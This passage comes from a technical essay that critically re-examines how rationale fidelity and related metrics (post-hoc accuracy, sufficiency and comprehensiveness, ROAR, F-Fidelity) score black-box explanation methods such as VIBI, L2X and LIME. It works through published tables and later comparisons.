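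Dropping terms can reverse the prediction even when every attribution is correct. Suppose φ₀ is a 0.50 probability of "positive", two words add 0.10 and 0.08, and ten others subtract 0.03 each. The full sum is 0.38, so the black box and the approximation both predict "negative". With k = 2, only the two largest attributions remain, and the sum is 0.68, which gives "positive". SHAP is marked wrong even though it correctly identified the two most influential words, because the ten smaller negative attributions together outweigh them.

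Saliency maps use the gradient of the black box's score for a class, that is, how fast the score changes when each pixel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed them in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they approximate the class score near an image I₀ by a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$S_c(I)\approx S_c(I_0)+w\cdot(I-I_0)$$

Here w is the gradient at I₀. The last term is zero at I₀, so this approximation is also exact there, and again only the restriction to selected chunks can produce a disagreement. If the terms of the unselected pixels drop out and the constant stays, the result is the expansion's estimate of the class score for the image with all unselected pixels set to zero. A Taylor expansion is reliable only close to the point where the gradient was taken, and a digit with 45 of its 49 patches blacked out is far from the original. A poor score may therefore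 reflect a bad extrapolation even when the choice of patches is reasonable.

Because of these differences, the comparison tests the approximators as much as the rationales. VIBI's approximator is a neural network that learned from thousands of inputs how the black box responds when most of the input is missing. Replacing it with a linear model would presumably lower VIBI's score even if the selected words stayed the same. In another respect, the comparison favors the older methods. They query the black box about the same input they are scored on, and LIME fits its weights to the outputs, while VIBI's approximator has to predict the output from the masked input alone.

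The inputs also differ. The approximators of LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are built only from the selected features, but in the same comparison VIBI and L2X use t\*, with its faint traces of unselected features and its 12 draws. In this respect, rationale fidelity is more comparable to the other methods' scores, and the choice between the two fidelity scores can change the ranking. For five words from a film review, LIME's 75.6% is close to VIBI's approximator fidelity of 74.4% on t\* but almost ten points above VIBI's rationale fidelity of 65.7% on t.

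Comparing the rationales themselves requires running the same evaluating model on the chunks each method selects. *Learning to Explain* does this by feeding the selected words to the black box.

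## Reading the published results

Bang and colleagues report both scores for two of their three black boxes, the LSTM for IMDB film reviews and the network for MNIST digit images. The table gives the percentages for L2X and for VIBI (β = 0.1) on 12,500 test reviews and 10,000 test digits.

| Input | Chunk | k | L2X, approximator fidelity | L2X, rationale fidelity | VIBI, approximator fidelity | VIBI, rationale fidelity |
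|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | sentence | 1 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 87.7 | 73.1 |
| Review | word | 5 | 73.8 | 63.8 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| Review | 5 words | 1 | 75.9 | 60.1 | 76.4 | 63.2 |
| Review | 5 words | 3 | 83.3 | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.0 |
| Digit | 2×2 pixels | 16 | 93.4 | 73.5 | 94.8 | 77.1 |
| Digit | 2×2 pixels | 24 | 95.1 | 77.6 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| Digit | 2×2 pixels | 40 | 96.7 | 81.1 | 96.2 | 91.5 |
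| Digit | 4×4 pixels | 4 | 95.3 | 65.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| Digit | 4×4 pixels | 6 | 95.7 | 51.1 | 95.6 | 70.1 |
| Digit | 4×4 pixels | 10 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 96.7 | 93.3 |

L2X and VIBI never differ by more than 1.4 points on approximator fidelity. Rationale fidelity is lower than approximator fidelity in every row. The largest gap is for L2X with six 4×4 patches, which scores 95.7% on approximator fidelity and 51.1% on rationale fidelity. VIBI scores 95.6% and 70.1% in the same row.

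VIBI's lead on rationale fidelity comes almost entirely from the digits, where the lead averages 10.5 points over the six rows. On the reviews, the lead averages half a point, and L2X scores higher in one row, 69.4% to 66.0% with three chunks of five words.

The percentages also have different chance baselines. Always guessing the same label would match the black box on about 10% of the digits but about half of the reviews. VIBI's 65.7% for five words is therefore much closer to chance than its 70.1% for six patches.

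### What the intervals cover

Bang and colleagues print a 95% interval next to every percentage in their main table. For VIBI's 70.1% it is ±0.9. The usual formula for sampling error, with p as the score and n as the number of test inputs, gives the same figure:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.701\times 0.299}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.009$$

The formula also reproduces the other intervals, except those for SHAP on the reviews, where it gives ±0.9 and the table has ±1.0. The table's value would fit a sample of about 10,000 reviews.

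The intervals show how much the score of one trained pair of networks would vary from one test sample to another. They don't cover variation between training runs, which start from different random weights and can produce different explainers and approximators. Bang and colleagues trained each method three times but reported only the best result.

If rationale fidelity were normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of five points, the best of three runs would be on average 4.2 points above a typical run. The best runs of two equally good methods would also differ by 4.2 points on average. L2X's lead of 3.4 points on the five-word chunks and VIBI's lead of 3.6 points on sixteen 2×2 patches would therefore be unremarkable, though a lead of 19 points would still be notable. It is also unclear whether the two scores in a table row come from the same run.

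### Does compression help?

Bang and colleagues conclude from the rationale fidelity scores that the brevity term can "help the information to flow purely through the explanations". Their supplement allows a more direct test of this claim, because L2X is the case β = 0 and the supplement includes six further values of β.

| Score and setting | 0 (L2X) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
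| Rationale fidelity | | | | | | | |
| 4×4, k = 4 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| 4×4, k = 6 | 51.1 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| 4×4, k = 10 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 78.2 |
| 4×4, k = 20 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 81.5 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 94.3 |
| Word, k = 5 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 66.6 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| 5 words, k = 3 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
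| Approximator fidelity | | | | | | | |
| 4×4, k = 4 | 95.3 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| 4×4, k = 6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 96.2 |

Rationale fidelity does not change in an orderly way as β grows, as it should if compression were responsible for the gains, perhaps by rising to a peak and then falling. With six 4×4 patches, it jumps from 51.1% to 85.8% at the smallest β, drops to 70.6% at the next, and then stays near 70% while β increases ten-thousandfold. With 20 patches, it loses almost 15 points between β = 0.001 and β = 0.01 and regains 12 at β = 0.1. Chance differences between training runs seem a simpler explanation for these jumps than β. If so, these differences amount to at least several points, even after picking the best of three.

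The sweep does contain some evidence for the claim. The supplement covers 15 settings, four for reviews and 11 for digits, and L2X has the lowest rationale fidelity of the seven columns in six of them. If the columns were equally good, L2X would come last in about two settings, and the probability of six or more would be just over 1%. VIBI also beats L2X in most settings at every value of β. So the L2X networks in this comparison were probably worse at predicting from hard masks.

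It is much less clear that the brevity term explains VIBI's advantage over L2X, because the term's weight hardly matters. VIBI beats L2X in 11 of the 15 settings at β = 0.001 and in 11 at β = 100. With a uniform prior, the divergence for a single draw from 49 patches can't exceed log 49, or 3.9, so at β = 0.001 the penalty changes the objective by at most 0.004. A penalty this small could decide between explainers that are almost equally useful to the approximator, but it would be a surprising cause of a 35-point gain. Bang and colleagues tuned L2X separately, so the two methods may also have differed in temperature or learning rate.

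The results in the main table also depend on the choice of β. At β = 0.1, VIBI has the higher rationale fidelity in nine of the ten rows. At β = 0.01, which Bang and colleagues mark as their final choice, it would be ahead in six, tied in one and behind in three. The main table also omits five settings of the digit task that the supplement includes. At β = 0.1, L2X leads in three of these, though by two points at most.

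### High approximator fidelity at β = 100

With four 4×4 patches, approximator fidelity is 95.3% at β = 100, the same as for L2X with no penalty. This is odd, because such a heavily weighted penalty should leave the explainer little freedom to choose.

If the prior is uniform and training found the best solution, we can estimate how much the explainer's picks depend on the image. An approximator that ignores its input and gives each digit 10% has an average log score of −2.3, and no approximator can score above zero. The explainer can therefore gain at most 2.3 by departing from equal probabilities. At β = 100, the penalty for any average divergence above 0.023 would exceed that gain. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.023 means that the explainer has moved at most 11% of its probability away from a uniform distribution. So about nine in ten picks would be the same as if the explainer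 had ignored the image.

This is probably because the approximator doesn't need a good selection, though this is an inference. Twelve nearly random draws of four patches cover most of the image, as calculated above, and the relaxed masks also let faint traces of the other patches through. If the prior wasn't uniform, or if training didn't reach the best solution, the true explainer could have been more selective than this.

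Rationale fidelity at the same setting is 68.1%, lower but still above L2X's 65.0%. The small remaining differences in probability may still rank the patches usefully, or four patches picked with little regard to the digit may be enough for the approximator to be right two times in three. A score for four randomly chosen patches would help decide between these explanations, but Bang and colleagues don't report one.

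In the row for six patches, approximator fidelity is similarly insensitive to β. Across the seven values, it varies by at most one point, while rationale fidelity varies by 35.

### Results that should not happen

When k rises from four to six 4×4 patches, rationale fidelity falls from 65.0% to 51.1% for L2X and from 77.5% to 70.1% for VIBI, while approximator fidelity rises slightly for both. The fall in rationale fidelity is unexpected because the best six patches can always include the best four, so adding patches should not make an explanation less informative.

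Part of the explanation is that each k requires new training, so the six patches need not include the earlier four. But a worse selection of six would still be a failure of training, and so would an approximator that predicts poorly from six patches. Other rows also suggest that training is at fault. Four 4×4 patches have 64 pixels and six have 96. When Bang and colleagues use 2×2 patches or single pixels instead, the same increase in pixels raises rationale fidelity for both methods. Even with 4×4 patches, VIBI's score falls at β = 0.1 and β = 1 but rises at the other four values. The fall therefore looks like an accident of particular runs, and the 51.1% is weak evidence about L2X's explanations in general.

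Another oddity concerns the older methods on the film reviews:

| Chunk | k | Saliency | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence | 1 | 38.7 | 72.7 | 49.5 |
| word | 5 | 41.9 | 75.6 | 50.1 |
| 5 words | 1 | 42.4 | 29.0 | 49.7 |
| 5 words | 3 | 41.4 | 67.9 | 49.1 |

With two labels, an approximation unrelated to the LSTM's output would score about 50%. LIME's 29.0% is too far below that to be due to chance. Reversing all its predictions would raise the score to 71.0%, so the approximation does contain information about the output, but with the wrong sign. The same is true of saliency maps, to a lesser degree.

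A mix-up of labels in the code could cause this. So could leaving out all unselected terms, which can reverse a prediction, as in the SHAP example above. In a positive review where many words of praise each add a little, leaving most of them out could push the sum to "negative", and the opposite could happen in a negative review. Five strong words from anywhere in the review might be enough to offset this, while five consecutive words might not. That would fit LIME's scores of 75.6% with words from anywhere and 29.0% with consecutive words. This is a guess, but under either explanation the low scores reflect how the approximations were scored, not whether LIME and saliency maps found the important words.

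LIME's results on the digits vary just as widely. It scores 60.9% with four 4×4 patches and 98.2% with 64 single pixels, which cover the same area. VIBI scores 95.9% with the single pixels. LIME has the highest approximator fidelity in all three single-pixel settings, none of which appear in the main table.

The F1-scores for the reviews also don't fit the accuracies. For one-sentence explanations, VIBI's approximator matches the LSTM on 87.7% of reviews but has an F1-score of only 0.73. With 12.3% errors, the F1-score for one label could be that low only if the LSTM gave that label to at most 29% of reviews. But in the sample for the human study, the LSTM labeled about half of the reviews positive. If the labels are roughly balanced, averaging the F1-scores for both labels can't give 0.73 either. Until it's clear how Bang and colleagues calculated these F1-scores, the accuracies are safer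 to use.

### What the human study measured

Bang and colleagues had crowd workers guess a review's sentiment from five words. They used 200 reviews for VIBI and 100 for each of the other methods, with five workers per review. They emphasize the share of answers that match the LSTM's label, which is highest for VIBI at 44.7%. The rest of this table is derived from their supplement's breakdown of the other answers, except for the last row, which has the separate ratings for digits.

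| | Saliency | LIME | L2X | VIBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label as the LSTM (%) | 34.2 | 33.8 | 35.6 | 44.7 |
| Opposite label (%) | 23.6 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 33.1 |
| "Neutral" (%) | 42.2 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 22.3 |
| Same label, leaving out "neutral" (%) | 59.2 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 57.5 |
| Digit rating (0 to 5) | 3.448 | 1.369 | 1.936 | 3.526 |

Workers who saw VIBI's words chose the right label more often, but they also chose the wrong one more often. Among workers who didn't answer "neutral", those who saw VIBI's words were right least often. VIBI's advantage is that fewer workers answered "neutral", so it seems to pick more emotional words, which often suggest the wrong sentiment. The eight-point gap between VIBI and L2X may be partly chance, because the samples are small and five answers about the same review are not independent. Bang and colleagues do consider the effect of neutral answers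 in LIME's case, where they attribute the low share of opposite labels to LIME's tendency to pick words such as "that" and "the".

The 16 graduate students rated four 4×4 patches per digit, from 0 for random highlighting to 5 for a concise explanation. VIBI and saliency maps scored nearly the same, with VIBI averaging higher on six of the ten digits and saliency maps on four.

These ratings rank the methods quite differently from the fidelity scores. With the same four patches, L2X has an approximator fidelity of 95.3% against 86.3% for saliency maps, but the students rated saliency maps almost twice as high. These results don't contradict each other, because the students judged how the patches looked and couldn't tell whether a network could recover the black box's output from them. The ratings do agree with rationale fidelity in placing VIBI above L2X. This is some evidence that VIBI's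 patches make more sense to people, but it doesn't confirm that the approximator relies on them.

### Later comparisons

Two later papers include VIBI as a baseline. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) introduces FLINT, which trains an image classifier together with an interpreter that takes the classifier's hidden layers as input. The paper defines fidelity as the share of images on which the interpreter and classifier predict the same class, which for VIBI is approximator fidelity.

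*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* introduces a method called AIM and compares it with others on text. It reports faithfulness, which it defines as the share of texts that the black box labels the same way when all but the ten selected words are blanked out. This test doesn't use an approximator.

| Measure | Data | LIME | L2X | VIBI | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
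| Fidelity (FLINT) | MNIST | 95.6 | – | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 67.3 | – | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 (color photos) | 31.5 | – | 65.5 | 93.2 |
| | QuickDraw (sketches) | 76.3 | – | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| Faithfulness (AIM) | IMDB reviews | 79.0 | 84.8 | 56.8 | 99.6 |
| | HateXplain (hate speech) | 80.6 | 75.3 | 67.3 | 93.0 |
| | AG News (news topics) | 86.6 | 90.1 | 66.6 | 97.9 |

Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't fair, because FLINT's interpreter has access to the hidden layers while VIBI and LIME treat the classifier as a black box. The comparison between VIBI and LIME is also uneven, since VIBI got 20 patches of 4×4 pixels and LIME got 40 patches of 2×2, which is half the total area. On CIFAR-10, VIBI's 65.5% may also reflect how hard it is for a separately trained approximator to imitate a much larger network on color photos. We can't tell from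 the score whether the patches were badly chosen.

In the FLINT paper, Parekh and colleagues also measure the variation between runs. They trained every system four times and report the mean and standard deviation. For VIBI on MNIST, the standard deviation is 0.7 points, about four times the standard error from sampling 10,000 digits. The intervals Bang and colleagues published are therefore probably too narrow even for approximator fidelity, which looks like the steadier of the two scores. Baseline scores also vary between papers. LIME scored 95.6% on MNIST when Parekh and colleagues ran it with the code Bang and colleagues had released, but it scores 85.9% in the VIBI paper, with the same patch size and number of patches, although on a different classifier.

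The AIM results are much less favorable to VIBI. On the film reviews, where the black box is a GRU (a relative of the LSTM), the ten words VIBI selects reproduce the label 56.8% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. The figure for L2X is 84.8%. The paper also removes the ten words from the review and measures how far the GRU's confidence in its original label falls. The average fall in log-odds is 2.92 for L2X, enough to take a prediction from 95% to about 50%, and 0.09 for VIBI, which would take 95% to 94.5%. This removal test comes closer than either fidelity score to testing whether the black box used the selected words, and by this test the GRU hardly used the words VIBI selected.

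In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer calls the film a pleasant surprise with great acting, after previews that "looked horrible", and the GRU labels the review positive. The words L2X picks include "enjoyed", "pleasant" and "great". VIBI's include "great" too, but also "horrible", "reservation", "rented" and "the". Across all the film reviews, 31% of the words VIBI picks are stopwords or punctuation, compared with 13% for L2X.

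The AIM paper judges brevity in the opposite way to VIBI. It counts how many groups of identical or related words the ten selected words form, and treats fewer groups as better. VIBI averages 3.9 groups and L2X 2.5, so VIBI scores worse. But Bang and colleagues wanted to avoid repetition such as "great, great", and by that standard VIBI's more varied words would be a success if so many of them weren't stopwords.

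AIM's results also help explain why scores can fall as k rises. L2X's faithfulness on the film reviews is 83.4% with five words, 84.8% with ten and 84.1% with twenty, and on the news articles it falls by 1.3 points between ten and twenty. Retraining for a new k can therefore lower a score a little even when no approximator is involved. The 14-point fall in L2X's rationale fidelity on the digits is much larger than these drops.

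A competitor ran these tests on other black boxes and over a range of β that excludes the value Bang and colleagues chose, so the size of VIBI's deficit may not be the same on their own networks. Neither paper reports rationale fidelity, so neither can be used to check the figures in the VIBI paper. The reversal between L2X and VIBI could also come from the change of evaluating model. VIBI's approximator was trained on masked reviews, while the GRU was trained on whole ones, and the GRU's label for ten words surrounded by blanks depends partly on how it handles an almost empty review.

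## Choosing which model reads the masked input

Any network that accepts a full-size input can serve as the evaluating model for a hard mask. The usual candidates are the approximator trained with the explainer, the black box, a new network trained on the masked inputs, and a network trained or fine-tuned on randomly masked inputs.

A toy case shows how much the choice can matter. An input has two chunks, each containing one bit coded as +1 or −1. The two bits are always equal, and both values are equally common. The black box outputs the first bit and ignores the second. An explainer selects the second chunk as the rationale, so the hard mask sets the first chunk to zero.

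An approximator trained on such inputs scores 100%, because the second bit always equals the output. The black box receives a zero where it normally gets +1 or −1, so it always returns the same label, which matches its original output on 50% of inputs. Both scores are correct, because the second chunk is fully informative about the output but the black box didn't use that chunk.

A high score from the jointly trained approximator means only that the output was predictable from the unmasked part of the input, and a low score may result from how the approximator was trained.

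### The black box itself

The most direct alternative is to run the black box again on the masked input, as the AIM comparison did. *Learning to Explain* calls the result post-hoc accuracy. Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, write it as an explicit formula, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i\odot z_i)=\arg\max_c f_c(x_i)\Big]$$

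Here $f_c$ is the black box's score for class c, $z_i$ is the hard mask for input $x_i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the two labels match. Replacing the first f with the approximator q gives rationale fidelity.

L2X does well by this measure. With ten words from a film review, a convolutional network repeats its original label on 90.8% of the test reviews. With one sentence, an LSTM does so on 84.9%, and with four 4×4 patches, a network that tells 3s from 8s does so on 95.8%. (The first figure appears in the paper as "0.90.8", but the text confirms that it is above 90%.)

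The sentence result can be compared with one in the VIBI paper, where L2X also picks one sentence for an LSTM that reads up to 15. There, L2X's approximator matches the LSTM on only 72.7% of hard-masked reviews. The 12-point gap is weak evidence because the two papers trained different LSTMs and explainers, but it suggests that a black box can sometimes handle hard-masked input better than an approximator trained on soft masks. Padding may be one reason. An LSTM that takes 15 sentences receives shorter reviews padded with blanks, so it has already processed partly empty inputs.

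A high post-hoc accuracy means that the black box outputs its original label when given only the selected chunks, surrounded by blanks. This comes closer to showing that the black box uses those chunks than anything an approximator can provide, but it isn't proof. Suppose the black box in the toy case has a fallback and outputs the second bit whenever the first is zero. The second chunk then scores 100%, even though the black box never uses it on an intact input.

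A low score has at least three possible causes. The chunks may be uninformative, they may be informative in a way that the black box doesn't use, or the blanks may push the output toward some other label. Panda and colleagues' second measure helps with the third cause. It is the black box's probability for the class given the selected patches, minus its probability given equally many randomly chosen patches. Both inputs have the same number of blanks, so much of the blanks' effect should cancel out.

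They tried this on a network that tells birds from trucks with 94% accuracy. When L2X keeps 20% of the pixels, its post-hoc accuracy is 51%, about what guessing would give, and its advantage over random patches is −0.017. The selection was thus no more useful to this network than a random one. On T-shirts and shoes, the patches with the highest GradCAM attributions do worse than random patches, by 0.11 with four patches and 0.20 with eight. (GradCAM is a gradient-based method that produces heat maps.)

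### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Post-hoc accuracy ignores the black box's confidence and never tests what happens when the rationale is missing. Two measures from ERASER, a benchmark for rationales in language tasks that DeYoung and colleagues released in 2019, do both. Let ŷ be the label that the black box gives the intact input, x₊ the input with only the rationale left, and x₋ the input with only the rationale removed. Then

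$$\text{sufficiency}=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(x_{+}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(x_{-})$$

Suppose a black-box LSTM gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on a full review, 0.80 on the five selected words, and 0.60 on the review without them. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Sufficiency is negative when the black box gives the label a higher probability on the rationale than on the whole input.

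Comprehensiveness handles the toy case well. Removing the second chunk changes nothing, so the score is zero, while removing the first chunk leaves the black box with no basis for its answer. But comprehensiveness can miss chunks that the black box used. If a review contains ten words of praise and any five of them are enough for a confident "positive", removing five hardly changes the output. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that the black box used a chunk than a low score is that it didn't.

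Neither measure depends on whether the black box relied on sensible cues. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a shortcoming. The paper deals with detecting poultry disease from farm recordings, where a classifier may rely on the hum of the ventilation. If an explanation names the hum and the classifier's confidence falls without it, the usual fidelity measures give the explanation a high score. The paper's alternative favors cues that several classifiers share and that occur at particular moments, which excludes a steady hum. This suits a vet who wants to know which sounds indicate disease, but an explanation of what one particular classifier used should still name the hum if the classifier relied on it.

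### Inputs the black box never trained on

The main objection to using the black box is that a review with 745 blanks is off-distribution. The usual version, which goes back to the work on retraining discussed below, is that we can't tell whether accuracy falls because information is missing or because the input is unlike the training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this too weak. They argue that nothing is ambiguous for a particular trained model, since replacing some features changed its output. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

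Their own objection is that people take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to inputs unlike any in the data depends partly on its random starting weights and other settings. In their example, someone trains the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for that token, which never appeared in the training data, so the model can't have learned that output from the data.

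To measure the size of the problem, they trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two text datasets. They then chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, removed them using five different methods, and recorded how far accuracy fell. Each method removed the same words, so any difference between the methods must come from how the words were removed.

Setting word embeddings to zero, as L2X and VIBI do, lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token did. BERT has an advantage over an LSTM here because its original training included mask tokens. Even so, a black-box score for five words can change by several points depending on what replaces the rest of the review.

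Counterfactual Training prepares a model for masked inputs by adding a randomly masked copy of every training example, with the same label and only 5% to 50% of the words left. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost vanished. Accuracy on intact inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average.

Hase and colleagues then compared explanation methods on both kinds of model. The table gives sufficiency scores on SNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Scores are in percentage points, averaged over several rationale lengths, and lower is better.

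| Method | Standard training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Random search draws many random rationales and keeps the one with the best score. On the standard models, it finds rationales that leave the model slightly more confident than the full input does. Such rationales are much harder to find on the models trained with masks. The relative ranking of LIME and Anchors also reverses. Each method explained the model it was scored on, so the rationales changed along with the evaluating model, and the comparison doesn't isolate that model's effect. But it shows that a ranking of explanation methods may not carry over from an ordinary black box to one that can handle masked inputs.

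Counterfactual Training is seriously limited for post-hoc explanation because it changes the model that needs explaining. It requires retraining that model, which someone who can only query a finished black box cannot do. That person could instead train a separate evaluating model on random masks, as the EVAL-X method does. Hase and colleagues object that scores from a separate model may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the original model. The same objection applies to VIBI's approximator.

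### Retraining on the masked inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a different solution in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the importance that an explanation method gives them.
2. Remove the same share of top-ranked pixels from every image.
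3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, and do the same for other shares and other explanation methods.

The new network has trained on images with missing pixels, so it should not lose accuracy just because such images are unfamiliar. If its accuracy still drops, the missing pixels contained information that the rest of the image didn't provide.

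Hooker and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with a deliberately bad ranking that put the informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. The benchmark's best-known result on real images is that many popular methods rank pixels no better than chance.

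If accuracy doesn't drop, either the removed pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information. In the toy case, removing either chunk and retraining gives 100% accuracy, because the new network learns to use the remaining chunk. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are removed.

Images contain a lot of such redundancy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applies ROAR to small color photos. For three of the methods tested, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy stays at its original level until 70% of the pixels are removed. The methods may have ranked the pixels badly, or their maps may be scattered, so that a network can guess each missing pixel's value from the neighbors that remain.

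*From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) gives an example of the same effect. An evenly spaced mask can hide most of an image's pixels without hurting the performance of a classifier trained on such masks, but it doesn't show which part of the image matters. Selecting whole 4×4 patches reduces the problem but doesn't remove redundancy between patches.

This would also explain why smooth importance maps do well on ROAR, since they remove whole regions at once. In the experiment with color photos, two methods with smooth maps scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared once its maps were smoothed too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), presented at a workshop in 2026, reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a successor that needs less compute because it avoids retraining. ROAR is still widely used, but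 when a method with smooth maps scores best, the result now needs to be checked against blurred versions of its competitors' maps.

Retraining also replaces the model under study. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of new models, so its scores indicate how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new networks also receive information the black box never had, the positions of the missing pixels.

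ROAR removes the rationale, but retraining also works with hard masks that keep only the rationale. The procedure would be to freeze the explainer, train a fresh network on t, and measure how often it matches the black box. Unlike VIBI's approximator, this network trains only on hard masks. If it also scores poorly despite adequate training, the rationale probably lacks the information. If it scores well where the approximator didn't, the approximator caused the low rationale fidelity. This would be a useful check on L2X's 51.1% with six patches, which looked like a failed training run.

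In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) use retraining for another purpose, to test whether an explanation identifies the true causes of a label, such as the part of a molecule that makes it toxic. They train new networks to concentrate on the parts that an explainer selects, then test them on data that differ systematically from the training set. The score is the percentage improvement over an ordinary network. They correctly argue that an explanation can have high fidelity without identifying the true causes. But if a black box relies on a coincidence, an explanation of it should identify that coincidence, and this score would penalize the explanation for doing so.

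### Fine-tuning on random masks

A network that trains on random masks has the advantage of not depending on any explainer. One such network can score every method, and the masks it trained on can't have taught it one explainer's habits. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine this with a limit on how much of the input the test may remove. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Copy the black box.
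2. Fine-tune the copy on training inputs from which a random selection of elements is missing, up to a fixed share β of the input. The targets are the true labels.
3. Ask the explainer for the s most important elements of a test input.
4. For the removal test, take out a random part of those s elements. For the keep test, take out a random part of all the others. Neither test may remove more than the share β of the whole input.
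5. Record how much the copy's accuracy falls compared with the intact input, and average over many random removals and all test inputs.

With d elements in total, the share of the s selected elements that the removal test takes out is

$$\alpha^{+}=\min\!\left(\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

where α⁺_orig is the share that the user asked for. The keep test uses the same formula with d − s in place of s.

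For an image with 49 patches, a four-patch rationale, β = 0.1 and a requested share of one half, the removal test takes out two of the four selected patches. The keep test takes out five of the other 45, because it reaches the limit long before removing half of them.

The copy therefore never receives the rationale alone. In this example, it always has at least 44 patches, so a good score doesn't mean that the four selected patches are enough. Scoring VIBI's hard masks would require a copy trained with up to 45 of the 49 patches (92%) missing. Counterfactual Training comes close to this, since its masked inputs keep as little as 5% of the words. F-Fidelity avoids off-distribution inputs partly because its test is easier than the one rationale fidelity requires.

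#### How well it ranks explanations

Zheng and colleagues test whether their measure can recover a known order. They mix increasing amounts of random noise into a reasonable importance map, which gives six versions that a good measure should rank correctly from best to worst. The table shows rank correlations with the true order across removal levels from 5% to 95%. A perfect result is −1 for the removal test and +1 for the keep test. "Black box" means removing all the chosen elements and running the original model. R-Fidelity is an earlier method that removes random parts but does no fine-tuning.

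| Data and importance map | Test | Black box | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photos, SmoothGrad-Squared | removal | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photos, GradCAM | removal | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet photos, SmoothGrad-Squared | removal | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet photos, GradCAM | removal | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
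| Boiler sensor data, Integrated Gradients | removal | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Boiler sensor data, Integrated Gradients | keep | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

On CIFAR-100 with GradCAM maps, ROAR ranks the six versions almost exactly backwards, and the unmodified black box isn't much better. F-Fidelity's ranking correlates positively with the correct order but is still far from perfect.

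The table omits the image results for the keep test because all four measures score 1.00 in all four cases. These results are relevant here because rationale fidelity and post-hoc accuracy are both keep tests. On these photos, the off-distribution problem spoiled the removal test but left the keep test's ranking intact. One possible reason is that scattered black pixels disrupt an image network more than one compact hole does. Noise scatters the selected pixels, so noisier maps would do more damage in the removal test and look better than they are. In the keep test, the same effect would make them look worse, which ranks them correctly. If so, the perfect scores are partly luck. The boiler data also show that the keep test can fail.

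The problem seems smaller for text. On film-review sentences and yes/no questions, running the original LSTM on the altered input ranks the six versions about as well as F-Fidelity does, and Zheng and colleagues recommend this simpler test in such cases. This is compatible with the large effects in Hase and colleagues' experiments, because blanks can shift every method's score by many points and still leave a clearly good explanation ahead of a noisy one. Two methods of similar quality, such as L2X and VIBI, are harder to rank than six versions with steadily increasing noise.

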